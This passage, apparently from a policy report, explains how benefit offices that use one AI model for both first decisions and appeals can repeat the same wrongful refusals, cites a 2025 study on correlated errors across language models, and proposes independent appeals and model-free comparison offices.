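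When an officer and the appeal officer rely on the same model, they may make the same mistakes. Tests in a single office won't reveal this danger, because the average error rate may be no higher than before. Suppose the first officer wrongly refuses 10% of people who qualify, all of them appeal, and the appeal officer has the same error rate. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of people who qualify are refused twice. If both rely on the same model and the appeal officer repeats half of the first officer's mistakes, 5% are refused twice.

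Buying a different company's model for appeals may help less than expected. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study used exam questions and a test of screening job applications, so the figure may differ for benefit claims.

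Appeal officers should therefore decide from the original documents, without seeing any model's advice. It also helps if a few randomly chosen offices keep working without the model, so that a mistake shared by the other offices shows up as a difference between the two groups' decisions. One advantage of a shared model is that a mistake found in one office can be corrected in all fifty, if the offices report such mistakes to one another and somebody reopens the old claims.
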